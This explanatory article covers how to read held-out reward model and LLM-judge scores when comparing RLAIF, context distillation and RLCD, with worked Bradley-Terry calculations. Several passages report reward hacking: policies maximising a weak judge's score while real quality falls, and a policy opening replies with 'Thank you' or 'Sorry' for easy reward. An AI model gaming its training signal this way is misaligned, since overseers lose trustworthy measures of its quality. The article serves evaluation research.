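# Interpreting Held-Out Reward Model Scores When Comparing AI-Feedback Training Methods

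## AI-feedback training and the use of a separate reward model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be helpful, harmless or good at a particular task. The second stage needs a signal about which answers are better, which can come from people or from another language model. Feedback from a language model, called AI feedback, is popular largely because it is cheap, and researchers keep proposing new ways to use it. To compare a new method with an older one, they often use a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They take a reward model that played no part in the training, use it to score answers from the models trained with each method, and see which model's answers get the higher average.

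If method A's answers score higher than method B's on a separate reward model, we can conclude at least that A's answers have more of whatever that model learned to reward. Whether they are better in any wider sense depends on which labels trained the reward model and how much those labels have in common with the ones used to train A and B.

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) compares three training methods in this way. Its models are small and old by now, but the paper is a good place to learn the terms because the pipeline is simple and it includes samples of the training data.

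### From a pair of answers to a trained policy

The *policy* is the model being trained. It receives a prompt, here a conversation up to the assistant's next reply, and writes an answer. Training changes how likely it is to write each possible answer. In these experiments, the policy starts as LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters and no prior training as an assistant.

In one of the conversations, a user asks which chips to use for nachos, the assistant offers a few poor ideas, including crispbread, and the user asks for other suggestions. LLaMA-7B wrote two replies, one proposing sweet potato chips and the other cheese puffs or "cheese chips". The two replies and a label marking one as better form a *preference pair*. The labeller, which can be a person or a model, follows a *labelling instruction*, in this case "Please choose the response that is more helpful."

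A *reward model* learns from many thousands of such pairs. It takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a score, and training adjusts the scores until the differences between them fit the labels. After training, it can score an answer that has never been compared with another.

Then, in reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Yang and colleagues used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, partly to stop the policy from fitting the reward model too closely. A method's *training signal* is whatever it optimises the policy against, such as a reward model, a judge or a set of labels.

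### Three ways to make the training data

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model does the labelling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the probability that a person would prefer the first answer to the second with the probability that a model would. The policy's starting model writes two answers to the same prompt. The same model then acts as the labeller and receives the conversation, the labelling instruction and both answers, marked (A) and (B). The researchers record the probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and use both as the label. The labelled pairs train a reward model, which then trains the policy.

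LLaMA-7B assigned the two nacho replies probabilities of 0.498 and 0.501, so the label carries almost no information. Yang and colleagues see this as RLAIF's main weakness, because two answers to one prompt tend to be about equally good and label noise outweighs the small real differences. A larger model does not always help. LLaMA-30B generated its own pair for the same conversation and assigned a probability of 0.897 to a reply that proposed sour cream or blue cheese over one that proposed cheesecake, although neither reply names a chip.

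In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran every comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaged the results because the order alone shifts the label. They also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They did this because a reward model goes stale as the policy's answers become less like the starting policy's answers it learned from.

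Context distillation needs no labels. The researchers add a short description of good behaviour to the prompt, such as "(giving a helpful response)" just before the assistant's reply, and the model writes one answer. They then fine-tune the policy to give that answer without the description. The procedure doesn't compare answers, so the result depends on that single answer being good.

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) keeps the positive prompt and adds a negative one, "(giving an unhelpful response)". The model writes one answer to each. RLCD automatically labels the answer to the positive prompt "better", without a model or person checking whether it is. As in RLAIF, the labeled pairs train a reward model, which then trains the policy. The two prompts should be worded as similarly as possible so that the answers differ mainly in helpfulness.

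RLCD can also mislabel pairs. In the nacho conversation, LLaMA-7B answered the positive prompt with "What is your purpose?" and the negative prompt with "You can have nacho chips and also nacho cheese chips." RLCD labels the first reply as better. The method assumes that such errors are rarer than the ones RLAIF makes when it labels two near-equal answers.

| | RLAIF | Context distillation | RLCD |
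|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | one plain prompt, two answers | one positive prompt, one answer | a positive and a negative prompt, one answer each |
| Label | a model compares the answers | none | follows from the prompt |
| Training of the policy | reward model, then PPO | supervised fine-tuning | reward model, then PPO |

RLAIF and RLCD differ only in how they make and label the preference pairs. Yang and colleagues used the same starting policy and training code for both, so any difference between the finished policies should come from the data, apart from the effects of some separate tuning. Context distillation also differs from RLCD in that it does not use reinforcement learning. If RLCD beats it, the reason may be the negative prompts or the reinforcement learning, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two.

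### Rubrics and judges

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 replaces the single question "which is better?" with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an *LLM judge* checks. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the approach back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which one fixed list of principles guided the AI feedback for every prompt. Many newer methods use criteria written separately for each prompt.

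In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on medical and scientific questions, using a rubric for each question to set the rewards. From the question and a reference answer, a strong language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and tagged each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy then wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged them. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With a weight of 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional criteria, an answer that meets two essential criteria and misses one optional one gets 2.0 out of 2.3, or about 0.87. In another version, which did better overall, the judge used the whole rubric to give each answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The training algorithm then compared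 the 16 rewards and made the above-average answers more likely.

Large developers use the same method. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek scored some of its search agent's answers against rubrics with a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement, while an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had stopped using ordinary reward models for tasks without easily checked answers. The policy itself now judges the answers, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering jointly.

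The choice of judge matters as well as the choice of rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one base model on the same rubric data with five different judges and found that the resulting scores varied substantially. Comparing two rubric methods that use different judges therefore also compares the judges.

### Why a method's own reward model cannot settle the comparison

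The rewards that RLAIF and RLCD policies reach in training can't be compared directly, because the two methods' reward models are trained on different pairs and their scores share no scale. A score of 2 from one may indicate a worse answer than a score of 1 from the other. Scoring both policies with RLCD's reward model would fix the scale but create a worse problem, because RLCD's policy was trained to produce answers that this model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Context distillation has no reward model, so it has no training rewards to compare.

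A judge's mistakes matter because training can keep raising the training signal while real quality stalls or falls, which is usually called *overoptimisation*. A high score on a method's own signal therefore mostly shows that training succeeded in raising that signal. In experiments at Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies with simple judges, which score an answer without reasoning about it first. Most of these policies ended up with the top mark from those judges, but a stronger judge that took no part in the reinforcement learning gave them lower and lower scores as training went on. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that when they trained with rubrics and a weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the scores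 from a panel of three other judges levelled off.

Human evaluation comes closest to measuring what most researchers want to know, which is whether people find one policy's answers better than the other's, but it is slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues collected 200 human comparisons for each pair of methods, compared with 1,000 from GPT-4. Lee and colleagues estimate that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

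A *held-out evaluator* is a reward model or LLM judge that scores the finished outputs and had no role in training or tuning the policy. It can score thousands of answers cheaply, and it puts every method on the same scale. Yang and colleagues could build one easily because their harmlessness and helpfulness prompts came from datasets that already contained human preference labels, which none of the three methods had used. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to score every method's outputs. RLCD scored highest in three of four settings.

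### What "held out" can mean

The phrase covers at least four different things, and an evaluator can be held out in one sense and not in another.

The first difference is the source of the labels. The evaluator in the RLCD comparison learned from human choices, while RLAIF and RLCD learned from labels produced without human involvement. In the Meta and Yale experiments of Liu and colleagues, the evaluator was a strong judge that gave no rewards during the policies' training but had labelled the data used to train the smaller judges. The researchers chose this design to give every model in the experiment the same target, but it means that the evaluator and the training signal can share errors.

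A policy may do well on conversations it was trained on and worse on new ones, so both Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested on conversations held out of training. In the RLCD comparison, the test conversations come from the same collection as the training conversations and the evaluator's training data, so a good result there is little evidence of how the policies would do on other kinds of prompts, such as legal questions.

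An evaluator can also start from a different base model. The evaluator in the RLCD comparison is a LLaMA-7B, like the policy and the reward models used to train it. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although their training judges also came from OpenAI. Their panel checks answers against the same rubrics as the training judge, so neither will detect a fault that the rubrics omit. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical test, by contrast, the conversations are new and physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4o-mini is the judge in both training and evaluation. Calling either evaluator "held out" would be misleading without saying what differs from training.

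The sense of "held-out" that is easiest to overlook is that the reward model was not used for tuning. For harmlessness and helpfulness, Yang and colleagues tried six strengths of the drift penalty and four lengths of training, which makes 24 combinations for each method. They chose the combination that the method's own reward model scored highest on 1,000 answers to validation prompts. If they had used the held-out reward model to choose, it still would not have supplied any reward during training, but the winning run would have been selected partly because it happened to suit that model. The final score would then be too high, and more so for a method that got more tries. Tuning can also be informal. In preliminary runs, the researchers noticed that RLCD's policy soon learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" for easy reward, so they cut many mentions of politeness from its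 prompts. That repair is sensible, but making such repairs while watching the held-out score is also tuning on that score.

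## What a reward score and a reward gap mean

The held-out reward model in the RLCD comparison was trained on labels from people who chose between two answers. They gave no numerical ratings, so a score such as 1.4 gets its meaning from the formula that links scores to choices.

### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams and chess players. Each competitor has a strength, and the difference between two strengths sets the probability that one beats the other. In a reward model, the competitors are answers to the same prompt. If r(A) and r(B) are their scores, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

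P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Suppose an evaluator scores A at 1.4 and B at 1.1. The gap is 0.3, exp(−0.3) is about 0.741, and 1/1.741 is about 0.574, so the model predicts that 57% of labellers would choose A.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions this formula makes about labelling. It assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each labeller adds a personal bias to that value and picks the answer with the higher total. The randomness comes from which labeller gets the pair, and the differences between biases must follow a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give a slightly different curve, but the logistic is popular partly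 because its mathematics is easier.

Training turns the formula round. For each labelled pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

| Gap between the scores | Predicted share choosing the higher-scored answer | Loss if the labeller chose it | Loss if the labeller chose the other |
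|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If labellers choose A in 57 of 100 similar pairs, widening the gap lowers the loss on those 57 and raises it on the other 43. The total loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.3. So a model trained only on individual choices can learn gaps that reflect how often labellers prefer one response to the other.

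### Scores have no natural zero

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant c to both doesn't change the prediction: (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Scores of 1.4 and 1.1 give the same prediction as 101.4 and 101.1, or −8.6 and −8.9. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the labels compare only answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences.

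A score of 1.4 for an answer about nachos and 0.2 for an answer about taxes does not show that the nacho answer is better, because each score may include a different constant for its prompt. One network scores both answers, so these constants are unlikely to differ wildly, but labels that only compare answers to the same prompt do not test them. Labels that compare answers to different prompts would, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in the usual practice of avoiding such comparisons.

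Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine several reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores. The median is meaningless if each model shifts its scores for a prompt by its own constant, so they added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

When researchers compare two methods on the same prompts, each prompt's constant cancels, so the constants do not affect the average gap. They do not cancel if the researchers score one method on 1,000 prompts and the other on a different 1,000, or if they drop failed or overlong answers from one method's average but keep the other method's answers to those prompts. A claim that one method earns "20% more reward" is meaningless because adding a constant to every score would change the percentage.

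Using the same prompts is necessary but may not be enough. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons are meaningful only between answers, or features of answers, that are linked by similar comparisons in the training data. If the evaluator's training data never paired a long, heavily formatted answer with a short, plain one, the gap between its scores for two such answers is a guess.

### The unit depends on the labellers and the training

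Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much unlimited comparisons can reveal about a reward function. If labellers never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order of the options, and doubling every reward would leave the data unchanged. If their mistakes follow a logistic pattern, becoming more frequent as two options get closer in value, the error rate also reveals the size of the reward gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

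Interpreting a reward gap also requires knowing how noisy the labellers are. A fuller version of the formula is P = σ(β × gap), where a larger β means more consistent labellers. The data determine only the product, so ordinary training sets β to 1, and labeller consistency then affects the size of the gap. Suppose 90% of careful labellers prefer A to B, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. If 40% of the labels instead come from people clicking at random, A wins only 74% of the time and the gap falls to about 1.05, even though the answers haven't changed.

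Noise can also vary within a dataset. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) groups labels by the values they reflect and divides the reward gap by a number learned for each group. Some prompts are also harder to judge than others, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares putting them all on one Bradley-Terry scale to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker.

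The meaning of a gap also depends on the training loss. In one version that *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) examines, people also record how much better the chosen answer is, and training subtracts this margin from the gap before computing the loss. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a gap of zero in ordinary training. This trains the model to spread its scores further apart, so the logistic function of a gap no longer gives the share of labellers who would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

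*RewardBench* (2024) scored the same inputs with many reward models and found that the distributions of scores differed widely. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which compute the score from the log-probabilities of the words in the answer, all gave large negative numbers. Researchers who use several evaluators often rescale the scores. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset. *DARC* (2026) subtracts the average for each prompt and divides by the spread, which also removes the prompt's constant. The table above does not apply to scores rescaled in either way.

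A gap of 0.3 therefore means something different for each reward model. Even if two models use the ordinary loss and predict 57%, they predict the choices of different people.

Researchers can check whether a model's 57% is accurate. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Using pairs held out of training, they measured how often people had chosen the higher-scored answer at each size of gap. For models trained only on helpfulness labels, the results followed the logistic curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident, so people agreed with them a little more often than the formula predicts. The check covers only answers like those in the training data, and the researchers found serious failures when reinforcement learning pushed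 policies towards much higher scores.

### An average gap is not an average preference

Papers usually report each method's average score. Putting the difference between two averages into the formula can give the wrong answer, even about which method people would prefer.

A method can have the higher average score even when the evaluator predicts that labellers would choose it slightly less often. For example, if method A scores 3.6 higher than method B on one of four prompts and 0.8 lower on each of the other three, its average score is 0.3 higher, which the formula converts to a 57% predicted preference for A. But applying the formula to each prompt separately gives 97% on the first prompt and 31% on each of the others, for an average of 48%.

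The reason is that the logistic curve flattens out. Going from a gap of 0 to a gap of 3 adds 45 percentage points to the predicted preference, and going from 3 to 6 adds fewer than 5. Both steps raise the average score equally, so a few very large gaps can dominate it. If every gap is well below 1 in size, the curve is nearly straight and the shortcut introduces little error. Otherwise, the right procedure is to convert each prompt's gap to a probability and then average the probabilities, which readers can't do from two published averages.

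The evaluator's win rate is a third quantity. It is 25% in the example because A scores higher on only one prompt in four. The win rate can also exaggerate a small advantage. If A scores 0.1 higher on every prompt, its win rate is 100%, but the predicted share of labellers choosing A is only 52.5%. Eisenstein and colleagues report both the average reward and the win rate, so readers can at least see when the two conflict.

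### Whose choice the score predicts

The 57% is an estimate of how people like the original labellers would choose under the same instructions. For the harmlessness and helpfulness evaluator in the RLCD comparison, the labellers were Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken links. On about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The dataset also leaves out pairs where a crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, so the scores probably overstate how decided people are when two answers are close.

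One of Bai and colleagues' test cases shows that such a prediction can be a poor measure of quality. Their reward models scored two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The fluent answer got much higher scores. People wrote both answers for the test, so they may differ from anything in the training data, but hurried labellers who don't check facts might well make the same choice.

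A reward gap measures how reliably labellers favour one answer over another, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement. If one answer contains a trivial slip that every labeller notices, nearly all of them will choose the other, and the gap will be large. The gap will be close to zero when two answers differ on something important that labellers can't assess, because their choices will split evenly.

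### What carries over to LLM judges

A reward model scores one answer at a time, which is called *pointwise* scoring. An LLM judge can do the same, for instance on a scale from 0 to 9, or it can compare two answers, which is called *pairwise* judging. Researchers can use many pairwise verdicts to compute Elo ratings like those used in chess.

| Output | Arbitrary constant | What sets the unit | From a gap to a preference |
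|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | one for each prompt | label noise and training | logistic function, if calibrated |
| Judge's mark, 0 to 9 | none in principle | the judge and its prompt | no fixed formula |
| Pairwise verdict | none | no unit | win rate gives the judge's preference |
| Elo rating | one for the whole pool | a convention for converting odds into points | logistic function, rescaled |

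The judge's prompt fixes the ends of a 0 to 9 scale, so the lack of a fixed zero point is less of a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same point about reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as toxicity ratings. The judge may still score answers to some kinds of prompts more leniently, so it is still wise to use the same prompts for every method. The conversion from a score gap to a probability does not apply to the judge, because nobody trained it to make a one-point difference correspond to 73% of choices. The step from 3 to 4 also may not mean as much as the step from 8 to 9.

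A judge's scores for two answers can disagree with its choice between them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that human ratings and rankings often disagree too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four judges pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring from 1 to 7, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing the answers directly. In another test, rewriting the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering changed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of those based on scores. Scores look more robust here, though a coarse scale that often misses real differences would also miss some irrelevant ones.

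A pairwise verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair. When the same models scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36. Repeating a comparison shows how stable the judge is, but a judge choosing A all 50 times doesn't mean that everyone would. Pairwise verdicts can also go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

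Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry strengths in a different unit. Bai and colleagues give the conversion as about 174 Elo points per unit of reward, so a reward gap of 0.3 is about 52 Elo points. Most of what holds for reward gaps also holds for Elo gaps. Adding 100 to every rating leaves the gaps unchanged, and noisier verdicts make them smaller.

An arena Elo rating summarises comparisons that the rated model took part in, whereas a reward model's score for a new answer is a prediction from the text. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot arena in which people made more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward model's training data usually compare each answer only once, and they do not include the answers that a held-out evaluator scores.

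Elo ratings from different judges are no more comparable than raw reward scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) rated the same policies with several judges and fitted separate ratings for each judge. They caution that two judges can produce identical ratings and still disagree about individual answers.

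## A worked comparison of RLCD, RLAIF and context distillation

Yang and colleagues presented the RLCD study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Few people would choose a training method based on its results today, but researchers still use its idea of labelling pairs by how they were made. For example, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) simply treats a larger model's answer as better than a smaller one's. In the RLCD study, people, GPT-4 and a held-out reward model all evaluated the same policies, so we can see where the three agree.

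### Seven policies and three evaluators

Every policy starts as LLaMA-7B. The trained policies differ in training method and in whether their training data came from LLaMA-7B ("7B data") or LLaMA-30B ("30B data"). With three methods and two data sources, there are six trained policies for each task. The seventh policy is LLaMA-7B without further training, called plain LLaMA below.

The comparison uses three tasks, each with about 40,000 training prompts. In the harmlessness conversations, the user often says something offensive or asks for help with something unethical. In the helpfulness conversations, the user usually wants information or advice. The third task is writing a story outline from a short premise. The prompts for the first two tasks come from Bai and colleagues' data. Yang and colleagues had no human preference labels for the story premises, so they could not train a held-out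 reward model for that task, and the outlines have no held-out score.

The held-out reward model, another LLaMA-7B, differs from the reward models for RLAIF and RLCD only in its training pairs, which people had labelled.

In the human evaluation, raters hired through the labelling company Surge AI compared RLCD's answers with those of one other policy at a time, using 200 prompts per comparison. They rated each pair from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). The researchers converted each rating into two scores that add up to 9. A moderate preference for RLCD might give it 6 and the other policy 3, and a tie gives each 4.5.

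GPT-4 made the same kind of comparison on 1,000 prompts, but had to choose one answer. If it refused or stated no preference, each policy got half a point. This happened most often on the harmlessness prompts, where the conversation itself could be offensive.

For the harmlessness prompts, people and GPT-4 also judged helpfulness separately from harmlessness, because the task asks for answers that are harmless but still useful. RLCD won or tied all of these comparisons too, mostly by smaller margins. The figures below omit the helpfulness comparisons because the held-out model gives only one score per answer.

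### The held-out scores

| Policy | Harmlessness, 7B data | Helpfulness, 7B data | Harmlessness, 30B data | Helpfulness, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLaMA | 0.26 | −1.01 | 0.26 | −1.01 |
| RLAIF | 1.11 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Context distillation | 0.80 | −0.19 | 1.07 | −0.28 |
| RLCD | 1.43 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 0.80 |

The two harmlessness columns share a scale, and so do the two helpfulness columns. Plain LLaMA has the same score in the 7B and 30B columns for each task because it is the same model, trained on neither dataset. Harmlessness scores should not be compared with helpfulness scores, because the prompts differ. Yang and colleagues may also have trained a separate reward model for each task, since they mention one held-out model in one place and several in another.

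With 7B data, RLCD leads RLAIF by 0.32 on harmlessness and 0.92 on helpfulness, which the logistic formula converts to predicted preferences for RLCD of 58% and 72%. With 30B data, RLCD leads by 0.30 on harmlessness and trails by 0.11 on helpfulness, giving predicted preferences of 57% and 47%.

These percentages are rough because they come from average scores. If the gaps on individual prompts were spread around 0.92 with a standard deviation of 2, the average predicted preference would be about 64% instead of 72%. Yang and colleagues did not report whether the reward model is well calibrated on these policies' answers.

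### The same comparisons by people and GPT-4

The next table compares RLCD with each of the other policies. The reward gap is RLCD's held-out score minus the other policy's, and the column after it converts the gap into a predicted preference. The last column shows how often people and GPT-4 picked the same answer on the prompts that people rated. It excludes prompts where GPT-4 gave no clear choice.

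| Task and data | RLCD against | Reward gap | Predicted preference for RLCD | People's scores, RLCD / other | GPT-4 win rate for RLCD | Agreement, people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | plain LLaMA | 1.17 | 76% | 5.44 / 3.56 | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| | RLAIF | 0.32 | 58% | 5.62 / 3.38 | 84.8% | 76.1% |
| | context distillation | 0.63 | 65% | 4.51 / 4.49 | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | plain LLaMA | 1.99 | 88% | 6.52 / 2.48 | 90.7% | 86.5% |
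| | RLAIF | 0.92 | 72% | 5.88 / 3.12 | 85.4% | 74.7% |
| | context distillation | 1.17 | 76% | 5.73 / 3.27 | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | plain LLaMA | 1.02 | 73% | 5.59 / 3.41 | 78.9% | 75.0% |
| | RLAIF | 0.30 | 57% | 4.71 / 4.29 | 60.3% | 75.4% |
| | context distillation | 0.21 | 55% | 4.80 / 4.20 | 64.5% | 75.1% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | plain LLaMA | 1.81 | 86% | 6.42 / 2.58 | 81.3% | 84.3% |
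| | RLAIF | −0.11 | 47% | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47.8% | 62.8% |
| | context distillation | 1.08 | 75% | 5.72 / 3.28 | 74.9% | 75.0% |

A predicted preference of 58% is compatible with a GPT-4 win rate of 84.8%, because a small advantage on nearly every prompt would produce both figures.

The three evaluations agree most clearly on helpfulness with 7B data, where RLCD wins every comparison by a wide margin. One test question is what Thomas Edison invented. Plain LLaMA answered with an alkaline battery and context distillation with the light bulb. RLAIF's policy wrote that Edison was an American inventor and businessman, which doesn't answer the question. RLCD's policy wrote a full paragraph about the light bulb, the phonograph and other inventions, wrongly including the video camera.

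Elsewhere, RLCD's lead is less secure than its three first places out of four suggest. Yang and colleagues report no error bars for any of the three evaluations, but we can estimate some of the uncertainty. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, an average over 200 prompts is uncertain by almost 0.3 either way, so scores of 4.51 and 4.71 are compatible with a tie. By that standard, people clearly preferred RLCD to both other training methods only on helpfulness with 7B data. On harmlessness with 7B data, they scored it level with context distillation, although it came out well ahead in both the GPT-4 and reward model evaluations.

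Yang and colleagues also tested whether an incidental detail of the setup explained RLAIF's poor results with 7B data. LLaMA-7B's labels are often close to 50–50, so they rounded each label to a definite choice of one answer. GPT-4 still chose RLCD on 85.3% of harmlessness prompts and 87.5% of helpfulness prompts. In another test, they used the positive prompt for both of RLAIF's answers, and RLCD won on 81.2% and 89.9% of prompts, respectively.

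Adding human labels had a much larger effect. With human labels on 20% of each method's pairs, RLCD's win rate fell to 68.9% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. So its large advantage on helpfulness applies mainly when there are no human labels. The researchers report only GPT-4's verdicts on these variants, not held-out scores.

### Helpfulness with 30B data

RLAIF has the higher held-out score in only one setting, helpfulness with 30B data, where it leads by 0.11. That gap corresponds to a 47% chance that RLCD's output is preferred, close to the 47.8% of prompts on which GPT-4 chose RLCD. Human raters scored the two methods almost equally, at 4.51 for RLCD and 4.49 for RLAIF.

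All three results are compatible with no difference. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate of 47.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 51%. If the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 2, the average gap over 1,000 prompts is uncertain by about 0.12 either way, which is slightly more than the average gap itself. These results therefore don't establish that RLCD is worse, or that people and the reward model disagree.

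Evaluators with similar averages can still disagree about individual answers. In this comparison, people and GPT-4 picked the same answer only 62.8% of the time, while random choices would match 50% of the time. When RLCD was compared with plain LLaMA on the same task, people and GPT-4 agreed 84.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues find the low figure unsurprising because both policies' answers are already quite good. They did not publish the reward model's choices on individual pairs, so we can't tell whether those choices match people's or GPT-4's more often.

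The Edison question shows how hard it can be to choose between two answers. With 30B data, the RLAIF policy wrote two sentences that mentioned over 1,000 patents and named light bulbs, motion pictures and the phonograph. The RLCD policy wrote a much longer answer that said more about how the inventions were used, but it then drifted into an advertisement for a five-question quiz about Edison and stopped mid-sentence. Some readers would prefer the extra detail and others the answer without a quiz.

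The uncertainty estimates above cover only the choice of prompts or ratings. Training the same method again could also produce a somewhat better or worse policy. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) compared these methods on newer models, with five runs of each. The rate at which GPT-4o preferred the trained policy to its starting model typically varied by 1 to 4 percentage points between runs, so a two-point gap in a single run is weak evidence.

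Their results also suggest that RLCD's lead over RLAIF depends on how well RLAIF's labeller works. With LLaMA-3-8B as the policy, RLCD won 85% on harmlessness and 88% on helpfulness. A version of RLAIF based on Yang and colleagues' code won 83% and 87%. A more careful version, in which the labelling model reasons first and sees each pair in both orders, won 88% and 90%. RLCD again beat the simpler version by a small margin, but the more careful version did slightly better than RLCD.

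### The order below first place

So far the evaluations differ mainly in how far ahead they put RLCD. They differ more over RLAIF and context distillation, especially on harmlessness with 7B data. The reward model scored every policy, so its scores rank them directly. People and GPT-4 only compared RLCD with another policy, so we have to infer the order of the other policies from how badly each lost to RLCD.

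We can convert each win rate w from GPT-4's judgments into log odds, ln(w / (1 − w)), which is the gap that would produce that win rate under the Bradley-Terry formula. RLCD's 82.8% against plain LLaMA becomes 1.57, and its 69.7% against context distillation becomes 0.83. Context distillation is therefore 1.57 − 0.83 = 0.74 above plain LLaMA. We can subtract the scores from human raters in the same way. RLCD got 5.44 against plain LLaMA and 4.51 against context distillation, so context distillation is 0.93 points above plain LLaMA.

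| Harmlessness, distance above plain LLaMA | Reward model (direct) | GPT-4 (inferred) | People (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD, 7B data | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.94 |
| Context distillation, 7B data | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| RLAIF, 7B data | 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| RLCD, 30B data | 1.02 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Context distillation, 30B data | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| RLAIF, 30B data | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

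The columns use different units, so only the order and relative spacing within each column matter. All three compare RLCD with plain LLaMA directly. The row for RLAIF with 7B data stands out. People and GPT-4 rate RLAIF about level with plain LLaMA and context distillation much closer to RLCD, but the reward model scores RLAIF well above plain LLaMA and also above context distillation. Its scores predict that 58% of labellers would choose RLAIF over context distillation, while GPT-4's log odds imply about 29%.

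Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. RLCD's GPT-4 win rates against RLAIF and context distillation are 15 points apart, several times the uncertainty in either. The scores from human evaluators differ by 1.11 points. The small negative values for RLAIF could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that RLAIF made the policy worse than plain LLaMA.

The inference could be wrong, because preferences do not always form a consistent order. Context distillation could do unusually well against RLCD and still lose to RLAIF, and only a direct comparison would rule that out. A minority of very high-scoring answers could also have raised RLAIF's average reward without raising its win rate. But people's scores also reflect how much better an answer is, and they largely agree with GPT-4's choices, although the scoring scale limits the effect of extreme cases.

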